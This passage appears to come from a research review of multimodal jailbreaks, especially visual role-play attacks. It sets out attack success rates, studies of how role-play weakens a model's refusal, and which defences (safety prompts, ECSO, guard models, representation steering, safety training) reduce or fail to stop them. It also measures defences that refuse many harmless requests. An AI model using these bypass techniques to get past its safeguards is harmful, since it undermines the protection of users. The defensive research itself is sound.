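*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a larger comparison of text and image attacks, found no general advantage for images. Twenty-six red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 363 pairs of prompts, each with a text version and an image version that used the same strategy. Seventeen annotators rated the harm of the replies without knowing which model or format had produced them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) repeated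 the test with the same prompts on newer models.

| Model | Year of test | Text success (%) | Image success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 30 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 12 | 5 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2025 | 63 | 61 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 2025 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 20 | 19 |
| Pixtral Large | 2026 | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen Omni | 2026 | 33 | 35 |

In 2025, text attacks worked slightly better overall, but image attacks worked much better on Qwen VL Plus. In 2026, the two formats were almost level on every model except Pixtral Large. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap narrowed mainly because image attacks succeeded more often than they had on those models' predecessors. Some of that increase could be due to different raters, since the second test used 12 annotators instead of 17, but this would not explain a change in the gap between text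 and images.

These attacks resemble VRP only in part. Of the 726 prompts, 254 used role-play, and neither paper reports a separate result for them. Of the 363 image prompts, 211 kept the harmful words in the typed text and used a harmless picture, while only 89 put the text in the image, as VRP does. The results are good evidence against a general rule that images weaken refusals more than text does, but they do not measure what a portrait adds to a persona.

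### Why role-play weakens refusal

None of this explains why playing a character makes a model more likely to comply. In 2026, studies of text models looked for the cause by changing the models' internal states and observing the effect on refusals.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested four open models with about 8 to 14 billion parameters. It paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and placed both in four role-play prompts. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and question set, and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged across the four prompts. For three of the models, the role-play condition also omitted a standard system prompt, which may have contributed to the drop.

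They then checked whether the models still registered that a request was harmful. Let r be the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with role-play. Their measure, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A ρ of 1 means that the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains in the original direction. For requests that the models stopped refusing, ρ in the later layers of the three models compared was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. For requests that the models still refused, it was 0.26 to 0.30 where the answer begins. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on the answer.

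Chowdhury and colleagues also split the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions on the task and the form of the answer. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. This makes the missing VRP test more important, since VRP's typed instruction also tells the model how to answer and could account for much of the attack's success.

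To test for causation, they shifted each model's internal states at the start of its answer towards their average values for prompts that lacked the component being tested, either the scenario or the persona. Undoing the scenario's effect, with no persona present, cut harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models, on requests not used to design the shift. Undoing the persona's effect cut it by 16 points on Gemma and nearly 4 on Llama, but left it almost unchanged on the two Qwen models. The method was far from usable as a defence, because undoing the scenario's effect also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

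Other work suggests that the persona matters more. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a conversation in which a Qwen model, playing a broker of inside information, moved away from its usual assistant persona as it complied. When the researchers limited how far its internal states could move, the model still played the role but refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

These studies used only text, so it is only a hypothesis that their findings extend to VRP. A similar effect is plausible because an MLLM's language model processes visual and typed tokens in one sequence and begins its answer at the same kind of point. But a harmful question in an image might fail to trigger a refusal at an earlier stage, because the model registers its harmfulness less strongly than that of a typed question. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by applying Chowdhury and colleagues'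 measure to the visual tokens of the written question and to the start of the answer, with and without the portrait.

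## Which defences reduce it

Ma and colleagues propose no substantial new defence. They tested VRP against a short safety instruction in the system prompt and against an existing method called ECSO, and most of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked against either one. Researchers published other defences in 2025 and 2026, but the main studies tested them on other attacks, so their effect on VRP can only be inferred.

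### The safety instruction and ECSO

The two-sentence safety instruction tells the model to watch for malicious content in both the image and the text, and to refuse any request that violates safety policy.

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") relies on the language model being better at refusing typed requests than requests shown in images. It works in four steps.

1. The model answers the image and the typed request as usual.
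2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image, guided by the typed request.
4. The model answers again from the typed request and the caption, without the image.

ECSO needs no training and no second model. However, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) note in *DefenSee* that it depends heavily on the target model's own safety training, because the same model has to catch the harmful answer and then refuse on the second attempt.

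The table gives success rates on RedTeam-2K, in percent. The averages cover the same four models.

| Attack | No defence | Safety instruction | ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRP on LLaVA-1.6 | 38.00 | 30.00 | 30.50 |
| VRP on Qwen-VL-Chat | 29.50 | 23.50 | 23.75 |
| VRP on OmniLMM | 28.50 | 19.75 | 25.75 |
| VRP on InternVL 1.5 | 24.50 | 23.75 | 22.25 |
| VRP, average | 30.1 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| FigStep, average | 19.9 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
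| QR, average | 16.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |

The safety instruction removed about a fifth of VRP's successes, about half of FigStep's and nearly three-quarters of QR's. VRP was the most successful attack on every model under either defence, and the instruction widened its average lead over FigStep from 10 points to 14. Later tests cast doubt on VRP's advantage over FigStep on undefended models, so its resistance to a safety instruction may be better evidence that it is the stronger attack.

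The instruction cut VRP's success rate by 6 to 9 points on three models but by less than 1 point on InternVL. It worked better against other attacks on InternVL, cutting FigStep from 22% to 8% and QR from 13% to 1%. However, the paper's main results give an undefended VRP score of 28.25% on InternVL, which would make the cut 4.5 points. ECSO cut VRP's success rate by amounts ranging from about 2 points on InternVL to 7.5 on LLaVA. Most of these single-model changes are within or close to sampling error. The averages across models cover 1,600 attacks each, and the margin of error for a difference between them is about 3 points, so both defences probably helped a little.

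### Why a persona might survive these defences

A general warning in the system prompt competes with VRP's specific instructions about which character to play and how to format the answer. Formatting instructions contributed much to compliance in text role-play. But FigStep also dictates the answer's format, and the warning halved its success rate. VRP's persona could explain why the warning affected the two attacks differently.

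The attack could get past ECSO in two ways. The model may judge its own harmful answer safe because a reply in a villain's voice reads like fiction, or it may flag the answer and then produce another harmful one from the caption. A faithful caption of a VRP image would contain the character's description and the whole question, which amounts to textual role-play (TRP). TRP worked about a quarter of the time on three of the four models, so even a perfect self-check might have achieved little on those three. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the self-check itself probably failed. TRP almost never worked on that model, so if the self-check had caught most harmful answers, VRP's success rate should have fallen far below 23.75%.

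ECSO's weakness against VRP may have more to do with where the request is placed than with the persona. ECSO stopped about 15% of VRP's successful attacks and 14% of FigStep's, although FigStep has no persona. Both attacks write the full request into the image. QR splits the request between image and text, and ECSO stopped half of its successful attacks. Ma and colleagues did not test either defence against TRP or report how often the self-check flagged an answer, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

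### What these defences cost ordinary users

Ma and colleagues do not report how much the defences impair ordinary use. A model that refused every request would score 0% in their test, the best possible result.

Later studies measured how much a model's performance on ordinary questions drops with ECSO and with AdaShield, a more elaborate safety prompt designed for structure-based attacks. The VRP paper does not test AdaShield, although four of the seven people who wrote its first version also wrote AdaShield. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences on LLaVA-1.5. The model's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 64.0 to 57.8 with ECSO and to 39.5 with AdaShield.

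Defences lowered benchmark scores less on a newer model. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO and AdaShield against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on standard benchmarks fell from 72.1 to 69.7 with ECSO and to 70.8 with AdaShield. ECSO cut the success rate of the image version of the attack from about 58% to 31%, a far larger reduction than it achieved against VRP.

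### Recovering the text and screening it

One way to let a text-only guard model check VRP's question is to turn the image into text first. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues have the target model transcribe all the writing in an image and describe the rest in one sentence. The target then restates any disguised request in plain words, and a guard model screens the result. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the target answers the original input.

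The test covered six attacks that put a request into an image, including FigStep. Guards that read only text blocked none of these attacks without the transcript and 67% to 90% with it. The table shows how many percentage points the transcript alone added to each guard's blocking rate, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target.

| Guard model | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
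| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | +17 | +28 |

The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection chosen because models often refuse its questions needlessly, so the guards should block a smaller share of everyday requests. The guards still differed widely. Llama Guard 3 increased protection by 70 points and needless blocking by 9, while WildGuard increased protection by 84 points and needless blocking by 69.

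The protection looks much weaker when the attacker can choose among methods. The study used eleven attacks, five of them in typed text, and counted a harmful request as answered if any of them succeeded. Without a defence, 89% of harmful requests were answered. WildGuard alone reduced this to 77%, transcribing and restating reduced it to 68%, and screening both the raw transcript and the restated request reduced it to 43%. That last setting also refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 26% with no defence. None of the 30 configurations tested brought the attacker's success rate to 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

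The study did not test VRP and explicitly excludes persona attacks, which it groups with attacks that leave no readable request to recover. But VRP's images contain the question word for word, so a transcript should recover it. The guard would then receive roughly the same input as in a text jailbreak, and Llama Guard caught most text jailbreaks in Ma and colleagues' filter test. There is therefore good reason to expect this defence to work on VRP, though the inference from FigStep is indirect. Screening the raw transcript would probably work best, since paraphrasing it lowered every guard's blocking rate by more than 40 points.

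DefenSee uses a similar idea without a separate guard. Software extracts the text from the image, and GPT-4o describes altered copies of the image that emphasise different regions. The target model then checks whether these descriptions and the typed request could together cause harm. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 to below 1.70% on MM-SafetyBench, the source of QR, but they did not test VRP. To limit needless refusals, the check runs only when an input resembles known attacks or does not resemble known harmless requests. They assessed ordinary use with MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding that does not count refusals separately.

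### Guards that read images

GuardReasoner-VL accepts images, so it should not need a transcript, and it reasons about the input before giving a verdict. When it was used in the eleven-attack test, the share of harmful requests answered fell only from 89% to 84%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 26% to 65%. WildGuard reads only text, but with a transcript and restatement it did better on both measures, with 68% of harmful requests answered and 62% of harmless requests refused.

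Some of the attacks that got past GuardReasoner-VL used disguised typed text, so the 84% doesn't measure only how well it reads images. The 17 points it gained from a transcript are better evidence, because the guard blocked more attacks when it received the words as text, even though the same words were already in the image. A service that adds an image-reading guard could therefore still miss a question printed under a portrait. FigStep was again the attack in the test closest to VRP.

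### Correcting internal representations

Wei and colleagues' method, JRS-Rem, changes the model's internal state as it begins to answer, without changing the input. It uses 50 harmful requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused. At each layer, the method subtracts the average internal state for the refused requests from the average for the answered ones, then scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction d that points from refusal towards compliance.

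For a new input with image I and typed text T, the method compares the model's state with and without the image:

Δh = h(I, T) − h(∅, T)

s = Δh · d

Here s is the part of the image's effect that pushes the model towards compliance. If s is more than a fifth of the length of Δh, the method subtracts s·d from the state before the model writes its first word. The rest of the image's effect stays, so the model can still use information from the image.

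On LLaVA-1.5, attacks that combined a typed RedTeam-2K question with a related picture and the harmful keywords in writing succeeded 49.8% of the time without the defence and 21.9% with it. On the HADES question set, the rate fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. The defence had little effect on how well the model answered everyday questions. The model's MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its ScienceQA score did not change. However, the study does not report how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such refusals were a serious problem for WildGuard.

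JRS-Rem was not tested against VRP, and the results may not carry over. The typed text in the tests above was openly harmful, whereas VRP's is not. When Wei and colleagues moved the harmful content out of the typed text, as QR does, the defence still worked but was less effective on LLaVA-1.5, where it cut attack success from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES and from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench. JRS-Rem removes only the push that comes from the image, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop text-only jailbreaks. Part of VRP's push may come from the typed instruction to play a role, and JRS-Rem would not remove that part. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed service could not add it themselves.

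Attacks can also be detected from the model's internal states. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier for each layer to estimate how unsafe an input is from the model's internal state at that layer. A second network learned the usual pattern of these estimates for harmless inputs and flags inputs that depart from it. On five attacks and three models, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, was above 0.999. The scores of the two groups therefore barely overlapped, but AUROC does not give the number of false alarms at a working threshold. The harmless training inputs were everyday questions about pictures, so innocent role-play with a pictured character might look unusual by comparison. The five attacks did not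 include VRP, FigStep or QR.

### Safety training on images

The most direct remedy is to train the model on unsafe images. Plain refusal training can make a model refuse too much, so *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason in four stages. The model examines the typed request, describes the image, considers the two together, then answers or refuses. Training used about 3,000 unsafe and 3,000 harmless examples, followed by 10,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning steps.

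After this training, text jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K succeeded against Qwen2-VL 1.46% of the time. The model scored 48.9 on a newer version of MM-Vet, compared with 46.8 after training with an earlier method, SPA-VL, and 17.7 with VLGuard, which trains models on examples of safe and unsafe instructions. The score measures useful answers of all kinds, so it can reveal a loss of helpfulness but not how much of that loss came from refusals.

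PRISM's benchmarks did not include VRP. Its second and third stages seem well suited to defending against VRP, because the model has to describe the picture and consider the printed question before it answers. No one has tested whether the model would do this faithfully after being told to play the villain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every VRP attack in the test by Huang and colleagues, which is some indirect evidence that safety training helps, but its developer may also have used filters that outsiders cannot see.

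### OmniSafeBench-MM: thirteen defences compared

The widest comparison is *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025), which assembled 13 attacks and 15 defences in one toolkit. Its introduction cites VRP as an example of role-play, one of the strategies covered, but VRP is missing from the list of implemented attacks and from the results, both of which include FigStep and QR.

An attack counted as successful only if the reply was harmful, did what the request asked and gave a reasonable amount of detail. FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.3% on ByteDance's Doubao. It succeeded 28% to 51% of the time on the five open models in the main comparison.

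Jia and colleagues added 13 defences to GPT-4o, one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for the attacks FigStep, MML and CS-DJ. MML disguises the request in the image, for example by replacing words, and CS-DJ scatters it among distracting pictures.

| Defence | How it works | FigStep | MML | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.67 | 56.60 | 23.00 |
| AdaShield | adds a safety prompt | 1.27 | 37.93 | 9.07 |
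| QGuard | screens the input | 2.60 | 0.13 | 18.67 |
| DPS | checks partial views of the image | 3.13 | 42.13 | 10.47 |
| MLLM-Protector | screens and rewrites the reply | 4.60 | 0.27 | 14.87 |
| UniGuard | cleans the input | 6.33 | 49.53 | 3.53 |
| ECSO | self-check and caption | 8.27 | 27.47 | 13.20 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | screens the input | 8.47 | 55.60 | 19.07 |
| Llama Guard 3 | screens the reply | 8.53 | 19.93 | 18.40 |
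| ShieldLM | screens the reply | 9.07 | 56.27 | 21.07 |
| JailGuard | compares altered copies of the input | 9.13 | 56.13 | 3.13 |
| LlavaGuard | screens the input | 9.20 | 56.27 | 21.40 |
| CIDER | compares the image with the text | 9.20 | 55.47 | 3.20 |
| Llama Guard 4 | screens the input | 9.40 | 55.67 | 21.60 |

No defence was best against all three attacks. JailGuard and CIDER nearly eliminated CS-DJ but had almost no effect on FigStep or MML, while QGuard nearly eliminated MML but had almost no effect on CS-DJ. Because results varied so much between attacks, a good result on FigStep is weak evidence that a defence will work against VRP. ECSO removed about 14% of FigStep's successes here, the same proportion as in Ma and colleagues' test on much weaker models.

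The guards may be better than these scores suggest. GPT-4o already refused most FigStep attacks, so a guard can lower the score only by catching the requests or replies that GPT-4o let through, which may be the least obviously harmful ones.

Training worked best against FigStep. VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 15.47% to zero, but the same method left Qwen2-VL with a helpfulness score of 17.7 in Li and colleagues' comparison. Jia and colleagues do not report how often any defence refuses harmless requests, so it is unclear from their results whether QGuard achieved 0.13% on MML by screening accurately or by blocking almost any image of that kind.
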